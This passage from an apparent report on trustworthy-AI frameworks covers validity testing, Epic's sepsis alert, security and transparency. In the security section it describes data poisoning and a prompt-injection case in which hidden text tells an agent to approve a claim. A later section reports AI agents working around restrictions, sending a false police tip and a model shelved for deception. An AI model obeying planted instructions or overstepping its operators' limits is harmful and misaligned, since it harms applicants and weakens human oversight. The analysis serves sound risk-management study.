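| Justice and fairness | 68 | Non-discrimination, diversity, access, remedy |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | Personal or private information |

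The remaining themes were less common. Freedom and autonomy appeared in 34 documents, sustainability in 14 and solidarity in only 6.

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023), a later and larger review of 200 documents, found that the most frequent themes closely resembled the same five. The original result therefore probably didn't depend on which documents the researchers happened to find. A company whose principles omit privacy or accountability is departing from common practice, and its customers can reasonably ask why.

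It is less clear whether the documents agree on anything more specific. The grouping is so broad that one document on biased data and another on compensation for victims could both count towards justice and fairness. Jobin and colleagues stressed that the documents differed in how they interpreted the principles, why the principles mattered, whom they applied to and how they should be carried out. On transparency, for instance, some called for companies to disclose source code, while others called for disclosure of how companies used data or what the system could not do. The manufacturer of a sepsis alert could meet one of these demands and refuse the others.

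The counts also don't show how many documents contained all five themes. The number could be anywhere from zero to 47, the number that mentioned privacy. "Convergence on five themes" therefore describes the collection as a whole, and a typical document may have had only three or four of them.

Some of these documents also borrow from others. The G20 governments took their 2019 principles on AI from the OECD's. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD and an ISO/IEC standard, and took several of its definitions for the characteristics of trustworthy AI from ISO/IEC. Shared wording makes the frameworks easier to use together, but if ten documents borrow from one, their agreement is not much stronger evidence than the original document alone.

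More than a third of the documents Jobin and colleagues collected came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country was represented except through international organisations. Jobin and colleagues warned that their search may have favoured documents in English. Companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18, so many of the issuers had an interest in how strictly AI would be regulated. Benefit claimants and hospital patients, whose expectations count under ISO/IEC's definition of trustworthiness, had little part in writing the documents.

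The agreement is good evidence about which subjects a new framework ought to cover, but weak evidence about what the framework should require. It provides almost no evidence about whether organisations follow what they publish.

### What handbooks add

Handbooks mostly start from similar components and add an order of work, methods, worked examples and forms to fill in.

The US Department of Health and Human Services published its *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook* in September 2021 for staff who were planning, buying or overseeing AI. It has six principles: fair and impartial, transparent and explainable, responsible and accountable, safe and secure, robust and reliable, and privacy. Each list in the table includes most of these. The playbook sets out what staff can do to apply the principles at each of four stages in a system's life, from the initial concept through design and deployment to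 operation and maintenance. It also separates the department's internal use of AI from its dealings with outsiders, such as the companies it regulates and the researchers it funds.

The stages matter because a component can call for different work at different times, which a plain list of components would not show. A fairness problem in the sepsis alert, for example, may start with a decision to train the model only on data from large city hospitals. That is easy to fix at the design stage, but once the alert is running in a rural hospital, staff can only watch for the resulting errors and perhaps stop using it there. The playbook came out more than a year before ChatGPT, so a reader who has to approve a chatbot will also need newer guidance.

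*Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* (2019), a guide for the British public sector by David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, focuses on recording the reasoning behind a project. It includes a template for assessing the project's effects on people, which teams complete when they formulate the problem and revisit before and after they put the system into use. Leslie also divides fairness into fairness of the data, the design, the outcomes and the implementation, which makes the work easier to assign. His use of "sustainability" can mislead readers who know other frameworks, because he applies it to accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, while in the EU guidelines it refers mainly to the environment.

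*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), by the IBM researcher Kush Varshney, is closer to a textbook. Its 18 chapters cover subjects that policy documents mention briefly or not at all, such as causal modelling and distribution shift (when the data a system receives in use differ from its training data). Varshney groups the qualities of a trustworthy system under four headings: basic performance, reliability, interaction with people, and alignment with people's purposes. Throughout the book, the reader has to solve fictional companies' problems as a data scientist would.

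His chapter on detection theory bears directly on the choice of a threshold for the sepsis alert. The standard method in that field starts from the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has sepsis, *M* the cost of missing a case and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If the alert stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If it sounds, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Sounding the alarm is the better choice when

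*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert should sound whenever the probability of sepsis is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. This method works only if the software's probabilities are accurate, so that about one in ten patients given a 10% risk turn out to have sepsis.

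This turns a vague disagreement about caution into one about a single ratio, which doctors, nurses and patients can discuss. But the ratio can't be derived mathematically, and any estimate of *F* has to include the strain on the nurses.

NIST publishes an online playbook with suggested actions for the 72 outcomes in its framework. Users can choose the suggestions that suit them and contribute their own. NIST also writes profiles that apply the framework to a particular technology or setting. One from July 2024 covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Other handbooks cover a single field, such as FUTURE-AI for medicine.

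NIST does not intend the actions it suggests as a checklist, and an organisation may adopt only some of the outcomes. A company can therefore truthfully claim to use the framework after choosing only the easy parts. A buyer would learn more from a list of the outcomes the company chose, with its reasons for leaving out the others, than from the claim.

### How politics changes a list

The wording of a framework depends partly on who negotiates it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU expert group, gave an example in a newspaper article in April 2019. He and a colleague were asked to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, industry representatives and others in the group insisted on removing the phrase. The published guidelines discuss "critical concerns" instead.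 Metzinger called the result deliberately vague and complained that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. The AI Act later prohibited some kinds of social scoring.

When governments revised the OECD principles in 2024, they added a passage on addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, and said that any response should respect freedom of expression. The United States adopted both the original principles and the revision.

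Fourteen months later, under a new administration, the US government moved in the opposite direction. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that NIST revise its framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The recommendation appears in the plan's section on free speech, which also calls for the AI that the federal government buys to reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas". According to a notice above the *Executive Summary* (2023) on NIST's website, the plan tasked NIST with the revision.

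Some of this is defensible. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, and if a government agency treats it as a risk for companies to manage, they may suppress lawful speech to be safe. The framework would still cover many false statements without the word "misinformation". If the benefits chatbot refuses a claim because of a rule it invented, it is inaccurate, and validity testing should catch the error.

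A test of validity checks whether a model meets its users' requirements, so it might find nothing wrong with a model that writes thousands of convincing false news stories at a user's request. A provider that wants to prevent this needs a name for the harm. Without one, its staff may find it harder to justify spending money on the problem.

The instruction only loosely fits the text of version 1.0, published in 2023, because the words "misinformation" and "climate" do not appear in its body. NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI addresses both subjects more directly. It discusses misinformation campaigns and compares the carbon emissions from training one large language model to those of 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York. Version 1.0 comes closest to climate change where it covers harm to the environment and the planet, including in its outcome on environmental impact.

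In its "Govern 3" section, version 1.0 of the NIST framework gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" in managing risk. It recommends that a team diverse in demographics, discipline, experience and expertise inform decisions. NIST's reason is that such teams share their assumptions more openly and so notice more problems. For the sepsis alert, a team that includes a night nurse and a statistician will probably foresee more failures than one made up only of programmers. The advice could keep professional diversity and drop demographics, but that would remove a reason to include people who resemble the patients.

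The White House did not tell NIST to remove fairness or bias. The framework lists these separately among its seven characteristics, so a revised version could keep them and drop Govern 3. The revision could also remove more than the White House asked, because the passage on fairness refers to "equality and equity" and an editor might read "equity" as part of the subject NIST was told to remove.

NIST was slow to make the deletions. In July 2026, a year after the action plan, its website still included Govern 3, with a notice that a revision was in progress. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0* and invited public comment. The illustration with the announcement shows the same four functions as version 1.0. The "SI" follows the federal government's change of vocabulary, as does the current title of *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's general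 page about its work on AI testing, guidelines and standards.

The number 2.0 means a major revision. Under the rule NIST set out in 2023, smaller changes would have produced a version 1.1. NIST had also planned a formal review of the framework by 2028 and promised to develop and update the document by consensus through an open process. The public comments will give some indication of how far that promise applies to changes that began as an instruction from the White House.

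Version 1.0, with its seven characteristics, remains NIST's latest completed framework, since a draft can still change. Organisations that cite "the NIST framework" in contracts or internal rules would benefit from adding the version number, because a hospital and its supplier could otherwise find in a year that they have agreed to different lists of characteristics.

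## Validity, safety and security under stated conditions of use

A hospital considering a sepsis alert will first want to know whether it works and whether it could hurt anyone. The frameworks use seven terms to cover these two questions. An alert can meet one definition but not another, although people often use several of the terms interchangeably.

The table simplifies the definitions in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of version 1.0 of its framework. NIST took most of these definitions from international standards and may change them when it completes version 2.0.

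| Term | Meaning | How a sepsis alert could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of a specific intended use | The hospital wants early warning, but the alert sounds only after doctors have begun treatment |
| Accuracy | Results are close to the true values, or to values that people accept as true | Of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, 30% have sepsis |
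| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | It produces no scores whenever the records system is busy |
| Robustness | The system keeps up its performance in a variety of circumstances | It works in the hospital that supplied its training data but misses many cases in the next town |
| Safety | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | When a blood test is missing it displays a score of zero, which nurses read as low risk |
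| Security | Protective measures prevent unauthorised access and use, so that data stay confidential and the system stays intact and available | A former employee can still log in and raise the threshold |
| Resilience | The system withstands unexpected events and changes, or degrades safely | After a power cut it restarts with yesterday's patient list |

A system can be accurate on a test without being valid for its intended use if the test's "true" answers are wrong. Suppose a benefits office tests its chatbot against ten years of clerks' decisions and finds that the two agree in 95% of cases. If the clerks routinely misapplied the rule on irregular incomes, the chatbot probably does too, so it is not valid for deciding what applicants are entitled to, even though it predicts the clerks' decisions accurately.

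A reliable system works under specified conditions, and a robust one keeps working when those conditions vary. An alert that runs for three years on the same wards without trouble, then deteriorates when the laboratory buys a new blood analyser, is reliable but not very robust. NIST notes that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Engineers who tune a model closely to one hospital's patients may improve its results there but worsen them elsewhere.

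A reliable system can be unsafe if its requirements overlooked a hazard. For example, an alert may show zero for a missing blood test every time, exactly as its programmers specified. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) cites ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard about hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the intended function is inadequate. An unreliable system can be fairly safe if its failures are obvious. If an alert fails often but displays a large warning each time, nurses can go back to checking patients themselves.

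Security differs from safety mainly because it has to account for people who may be trying to cause the failure. NIST treats resilience as part of security, but resilience also matters when nobody is to blame, as in a flood. If criminals break into a hospital's network and shut it down, the hospital's security has failed, but its resilience was good if the nurses can carry on with paper charts and the alert restarts the next morning with its data intact.

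### The conditions behind each claim

Most of these properties depend on how a system is used. Reliability holds "under given conditions", safety "under defined conditions", and validity for "a specific intended use". A vendor's statement that its sepsis alert catches 90% of cases is therefore incomplete. The hospital also needs to know which patients the vendor tested, how it defined sepsis, how long before onset the alert sounded, and which blood results were available by then.

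The provider should state the conditions of use when it specifies the system's intended purpose. In Ferrario's reading, the EU's AI Act makes that purpose part of a baseline against which the provider judges later changes. He recommends that providers state the purpose more precisely, in testable terms. For example, a test could show whether a system "warns of sepsis at least two hours before onset in adults on general wards", whereas "supports clinicians in managing sepsis" is too vague to test.

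Claims of robustness are also limited to conditions like those tested, even though NIST extends robustness to uses that nobody anticipated. A tester still has to choose which circumstances to try. A vendor that tested its alert in five hospitals can therefore claim robustness only for hospitals resembling those five.

Providers can also exploit the stated conditions of use. A company whose alert performs badly on patients with cancer can exclude them from the intended purpose, and its performance figures will improve without any change to the software. The exclusion may be honest and sensible, but a hospital where a quarter of the patients have cancer would need to notice it.

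### Epic's sepsis alert

In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for patients' records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation, meaning a test by people other than the developer on patients whose data the developer had not used. The results were much worse than Epic's own. Singh discusses them in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

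The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The alert sounded in 6,971 hospitalisations. It identified 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, giving it a sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases caught) of 33%. Its specificity, the share of hospitalisations without sepsis in which it did not sound, was 83%.

Only about one alert in eight was right, which may seem surprising given a specificity of 83%. The explanation is that sepsis is uncommon. Before any alert, the odds that a patient had sepsis were 2,552 to 35,903, or about 1 to 14. The alert sounded for 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without, so it was about twice as likely to sound for a patient who had it. Hearing the alert therefore doubled the odds, from 1 to 14 to about 1 to 7. That means seven false alarms for every true one. In general,

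odds after an alert = odds before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

Under the same formula, the chance that an alert is correct depends heavily on where a hospital uses it. On a ward where 2% of patients develop sepsis, the odds of sepsis are 1 to 49 before an alert and about 1 to 25 after one. In an intensive care unit where 20% develop it, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 2. So the same software could be right once in 26 alerts on the ward and once in three in intensive care, even if its sensitivity and specificity were the same in both places. In practice, they often differ.

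Even fewer alerts were useful, because doctors had already recognised many of the cases. The alert identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations in which it sounded.

Epic's own figures came from a different test. The usual summary measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, whereas the Michigan team found 0.63. Singh explained that Epic had used hospitals' billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after the intervention. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. The two groups had tested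 the model for different purposes, and Epic's was less useful to a doctor who wanted a warning.

According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers in a later study at the same hospital reanalysed the scores of 77,000 adults. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% for scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicions, such as orders for tests. Some decline is natural, since any model has less data early on, but a fall to 53% suggests that it added very little. The model was therefore not valid for early warning, despite being fairly accurate over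 the whole stay.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations of the model's first version.

#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using it. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, so the older results mattered to them.

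Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they set the alert threshold in each to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
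| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The new version did better than the old one in all four systems. When the old version was also set to catch 60% of cases in the same patients, only 7% to 14% of its alerts were right. The new version also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. Its AUC fell by no more than 0.03 when the analysis included only scores from before the first sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis.

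At Michigan, the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases, up from 33% in 2021, but the share of alerts that were correct was almost unchanged, at 13% compared with 12%. However, the researchers had changed the definition of sepsis, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

The differences between hospitals are large enough to matter to a buyer. MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was more than twice as high at Emory as at Michigan, so Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

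The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alert gave a usable warning in 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of the total. An alert could hardly have given the excluded patients much notice, but a hospital that sees only the 60% figure will expect too much of the alert.

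The way researchers count alerts also changes the result. The figures in the table count each hospital visit once. If every high score instead counts as an alert, and an alert is correct only if sepsis follows within 12 hours, a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Hospitals can reduce interruptions by silencing repeat alerts for some hours, but most of the remaining alerts are still wrong.

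These results may still overstate how well the new version performs. Epic trained it on the same definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used to test it, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, but trained the old version on billing codes. The definition also counts an infection only if staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals introduced the new version, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely. They did not study whether the alert saved lives.

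### How much testing can show

The sepsis studies measured common errors. Other failures are rare but much worse, and they are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a benefits office worries that its chatbot might invent a legal rule and cost a family its income. The office tests the chatbot on *n* cases and finds no invented rules.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through all *n* without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The office wants the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with its clean record, and by convention it stops where that record would have had only a 5% chance:

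(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is approximately −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they call the shortcut the rule of three.

After 300 clean cases, the office can rule out failure rates above about 1%. To show that the chatbot invents a rule in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, it needs about 30,000 clean ones. A single failure raises that to roughly 47,000 cases. Somebody who knows the law has to read every draft, which is a lot of work for a benefits office, but a national agency could manage it.

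Testing alone is impractical for demonstrating the strictest targets. Aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to a rate on the order of one per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure. This would take a single machine more than 340,000 years, or 10,000 machines 34 years, running day and night.

Real tests usually show less than the rule suggests, because its assumptions rarely hold completely:

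- The cases have to be independent. If the office writes 300 cases and has software reword each of them a hundred times, it has 30,000 tests but perhaps not much more evidence than 300 would give.
- The cases have to resemble those the system will meet. If only 300 of the 30,000 come from people with irregular incomes, the bound for that group is 1%.
- The tester has to notice failures. If the reviewers spot only half of the invented rules, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.
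- The system has to stay the same. A provider that retrains its model every night has, strictly speaking, a new system each morning. It needs some argument that the old results still apply.

A provider of a high-stakes system therefore needs other kinds of evidence. It can limit the damage from a failure, for instance by having the chatbot quote the rule it relies on and blocking any draft whose rule is not in the official text. It can keep the critical part simple enough to prove correct, although a proof covers only what the engineers thought to specify. It can run the new system alongside the old practice before anyone acts on its results. Engineers in safety-critical industries often combine such evidence with test results in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for its stated use.

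A second safeguard helps much more if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the chatbot invents a rule in 1 of 10,000 cases, and an automatic check misses 1 in 10,000 invented rules. If these failures are independent, a false rule gets through once in 100 million cases. But if 1% of the invented rules come from an error in a legal database that the check also uses, the check will miss those, and a false rule will get through about once in a million cases, a hundred times as often. No feasible amount of testing would distinguish the two cases in advance, so the designer has to look for shared causes directly.

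### Attackers

The rule of three doesn't apply to security, because attackers choose their cases. If one strange sentence in ten million makes the chatbot approve any claim, random testing will almost certainly miss it. Once somebody finds the sentence and posts it online, the chatbot will fail every time someone uses it.

Security testers therefore start from what an attacker might want and be able to do. In a NIST draft of 9 November 2026, Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Among the kinds of attack it lists as keywords are

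- data poisoning, such as slipping false patient records into the data that train a sepsis alert,
- evasion, such as wording an application so that a fraud detector passes it,
- breaches of privacy, such as getting a model to reveal details of the people in its training data, and
- abuse, such as turning a benefits chatbot to a purpose of the attacker's own.

A classification like this mainly helps people notice what they have left out. For example, a hospital may have protected its alert well against intruders but never asked who can edit the training data. The classification doesn't show how likely each attack is or how much protection is enough.

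The draft updates an edition from March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, summarises that earlier edition. According to NIST (2026), which invited comments until 18 December, the new edition concentrates on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, often with tools such as a web browser or an email account. This ability to act gives attackers more ways to cause harm. For example, an applicant might hide white text in a scanned letter, telling the software to approve the claim. A chatbot that only drafts decisions would produce a bad draft, which a clerk might catch, but an agent with access to the payment system might send the money.

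NIST now presents security as work that continues after a system's release. In June 2026, it announced a mathematical proof that extends the reasoning of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continually monitoring and updating systems (NIST, 2026). The practical argument for doing so is strong even without the proof, because attackers keep trying after testing ends.

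### Systems without a bounded purpose

Every figure so far assumes that someone has specified what the system is for. Companies that sell general-purpose models leave most of that specification to their customers. With an agent, even the customer may specify only the goal.

The frameworks' definitions are seriously difficult to apply to a system with no specific intended use. NIST defines validation as confirming that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, so the system can't be validated until somebody specifies one. "Helping people with office work" is too broad, because nobody could draw a representative sample of cases from it, and without such a sample a clean test record puts no bound on the failure rate.

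The argument also assumes that these systems have uses beyond any list their providers could test. This is fairly obvious for general-purpose models, since customers find new uses every day. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that agents can also devise new sequences of actions and change tactics as they go, that errors can accumulate from step to step, and that some actions are irreversible. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. An agent's earlier actions also determine which situations it meets later, so the tester can't list all those situations beforehand.

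Recent evidence supports this premise. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, the AI company Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during testing and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that month in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* that one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam.

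Anthropic considered the impact minimal, and the incidents seem to have caused little harm to anyone. They still matter here because some happened during tests. Testing a sepsis alert on old records can't hurt a patient, but a realistic test of an agent may run on the public internet, where it can affect other people. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes them safer but less like the conditions in which customers use the models.

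*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published the same month by NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, calls such events "control incidents". An agent causes one when it takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and that breach the limits the operator has set on its task or on human oversight. The definition separates a failure of control from a hijacking, which is a matter of security. It also covers limits that are only "implicit". That seems right, since few operators would think to forbid an agent to send tips to the police. But it means that some of the "given conditions" are unwritten, and testers can't systematically check a system against those.

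It would follow that nobody can show that a general-purpose agent is valid, reliable or safe in general, only that it is for a particular use. I think this is broadly correct, but it doesn't make general tests useless.

Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Almost any use requires a model not to deceive its user, so a company can reject a deceptive model without knowing what its customers will do with it. Passing such tests shows much less about whether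 a model suits a particular use, because an honest and obedient model may still get the rules on housing benefit wrong.

#### Restricting the setting

The most direct remedy is to give the system a limited purpose. Al-Refai and colleagues describe how engineers applying ISO 21448 define the conditions in which an automated vehicle may operate, then make the vehicle detect when it has left those conditions and respond safely, for example by stopping. A benefits office could similarly let an agent read application files and draft letters, but give it no means of sending letters, making payments or opening websites.

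Whether this works depends on how the office enforces the limits. An instruction not to use the internet works only if the agent complies, and the models in Anthropic's report often worked around restrictions. An agent with no network connection has much less opportunity to do so. Detecting that a system is operating outside its stated conditions is also harder in an office than on a road. A car can sense heavy rain, but it is not obvious how a chatbot would detect that a claim involves a kind of foreign pension missing from all its tests.

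Restrictions also remove some of what the customer paid for, since an agent that can't send letters saves less work. They are probably still worthwhile for high-stakes uses, because the other remedies work much better when the system has a limited range of actions.

#### Assessing each deployment

If a system is valid only for a particular use, deployers could each test it for their own use. Wong and colleagues recommend this for sepsis alerts, and the differences between the four health systems they studied are a good reason to do it.

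Many deployers have too little data to estimate a system's performance precisely. A small hospital with 50 sepsis cases a year might find that its alert detects 30 of them, or 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The hospital could also use evidence from other hospitals, but someone would have to decide whether their systems are the same as its own. Ferrario discusses a similar dispute about two face-recognition systems that one vendor offers to different airports. The officials regard the systems as equivalent, while the vendor says the faster one is a different product. He finds that the AI Act has no test of its own for settling such disputes and mostly leaves them to other rules and standards.

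A local test of an agent is also limited to the tasks that staff give the agent during the trial, and they may well give it other tasks once they are used to it.

#### Monitoring in use

Monitoring can catch problems that testing missed. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), two groups of advisers to the European Commission called for continuous monitoring, independent evaluations and reporting of near misses. They also wanted stronger testing and human oversight for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The American agencies' ten voluntary practices cover detecting unexpected activity, shutting it down and notifying the people affected, and one is to check that the monitors themselves work.

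Monitoring only helps after something has gone wrong, and the delay can be long. The Philadelphia police complained that two months had passed before anyone detected and reported a false tip. Suppose an office uses an AI agent to decide 1,000 claims a day, and the agent makes a disastrous error in 1 of every 10,000. If the office takes 60 days to notice, it should expect about six such errors. That may be tolerable if the office can repay the affected families and apologize, but not if they have lost their homes. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for testing where people can reverse the system's actions.

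#### Making someone responsible for the new purpose

Under the AI Act, a deployer that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duty to assess it. This gives deployers a reason to think before they use a general-purpose chatbot on benefit files, and it puts the duty on the party that knows the new purpose.

The rule requires evidence but doesn't make it easier to get. A benefits office that becomes a provider still needs its 30,000 test cases, and it may know less about the model than the company that built it. The rule also works best when a person has made an identifiable decision to change the purpose. If a clerk asks an agent to "sort out" a family's file and the agent contacts their landlord, the office never decided to use AI to deal with landlords. The office could hardly blame the software, and a regulator might reasonably ask why the agent could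 contact anyone at all.

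## Transparency, human oversight and accountability

If an AI agent contacts a family's landlord without permission, the family will want to know what it did and why, whether anyone could have stopped it, and who will put things right. Frameworks address these questions under the headings of transparency, human oversight and accountability. Lawmakers rely especially on human oversight, although experiments suggest that people miss many of the errors they should catch.

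### What happened, how and why

NIST distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability by the questions they help people answer about a system. Transparency gives people who deal with the system information about it and its output, so they can find out what happened. Explainability describes the mechanism, to show how the system reached a decision. Interpretability gives the output a meaning that readers can relate to the system's purpose, so they can understand why the system made that decision.

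Suppose a bank uses a scoring model and refuses Elena a loan. The refusal letter tells her that version 4.2 of the model scored her application on 3 March, using her account records and a file from a credit agency, and that no employee looked at the application. The letter is transparent because she learns what happened and can ask the agency for her file, but it doesn't explain how the model used the file or why the result counted against her.

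The bank might instead send her only the model's arithmetic, such as account age −0.41, credit utilisation −0.22 and income +0.18. A statistician could see how the model reached its total, but Elena couldn't tell what the total means, and the letter wouldn't mention the credit agency. Or the bank might write that it expects 14% of applicants like her to miss three payments within two years, and that it lends only when that figure is below 10%. She would then understand what the refusal means, but not how the bank arrived at 14% or whose data it used.

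"How" and "why" overlap. Elena would probably find a sentence like "we would have approved the loan if your account had been open for a year" most useful, and it explains a bit of both. Many researchers call a model interpretable when a person can follow its whole calculation, which is closer to what NIST means by explainability. A buyer who wants an "interpretable" system should therefore specify what its users need to understand.

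### Model cards, datasheets and logs

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that developers publish with a model. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed similar datasheets for datasets, based on the sheets that come with electronic components. Both describe a system in general, whereas an event log records individual cases.

| Record | Usual contents | Who can use it | What it might reveal about Elena's refusal |
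|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended uses, test results for different groups, known limits | Buyers, deployers, auditors | The provider never tested the model on self-employed people |
| Dataset documentation | Who collected the data, from whom and how; gaps; later changes | Developers, auditors, researchers | The training data cover only people who received loans |
| Event log | Time, model version, inputs, output, staff actions | Deployers, investigators, regulators | The agency's file contained two dates of birth |

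Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes the logs must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. According to *Article 12 Record Keeping*, those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

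Other providers have more freedom over what to log, and their choices can decide a later dispute. If a benefits office's log shows only that a clerk signed a refusal, an investigator can't tell whether the clerk reviewed the case carefully or just clicked a button. It would help if the log also showed whether the clerk opened the applicant's file, and for how long. Applicants rarely see these records, so someone at the office or the bank has to turn them into an answer the applicant can use.

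### Explaining a black box, or avoiding one

Some models, known as black boxes, are so complicated that nobody can follow their calculations. Developers often add a second program to explain a black box's output after it is produced. A popular method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of Elena's application, runs them through the model and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights serve as the reasons for refusing her application.

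Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues against relying on simpler models to explain black-box ones. A simpler model can't match the original in every case; if it did, it could replace the original. Suppose a bank uses a black-box model to decide on loans, and a simpler model agrees with 90% of its refusals. For 1,000 of every 10,000 people refused, the simpler model would have approved the loan, so it can't give the real reasons for those refusals.

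Rudin also disputes the usual argument for black boxes, that they are more accurate. She finds that simple models often do about as well when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and income. In her best-known example, a short list of rules using only age, sex and number of past offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use, on data from Broward County in Florida. Her suggested explanation is that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

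Cynthia Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black-box model for a high-stakes decision if an equally good interpretable model exists. As a milder measure, she proposes requiring anyone who sells a black-box model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

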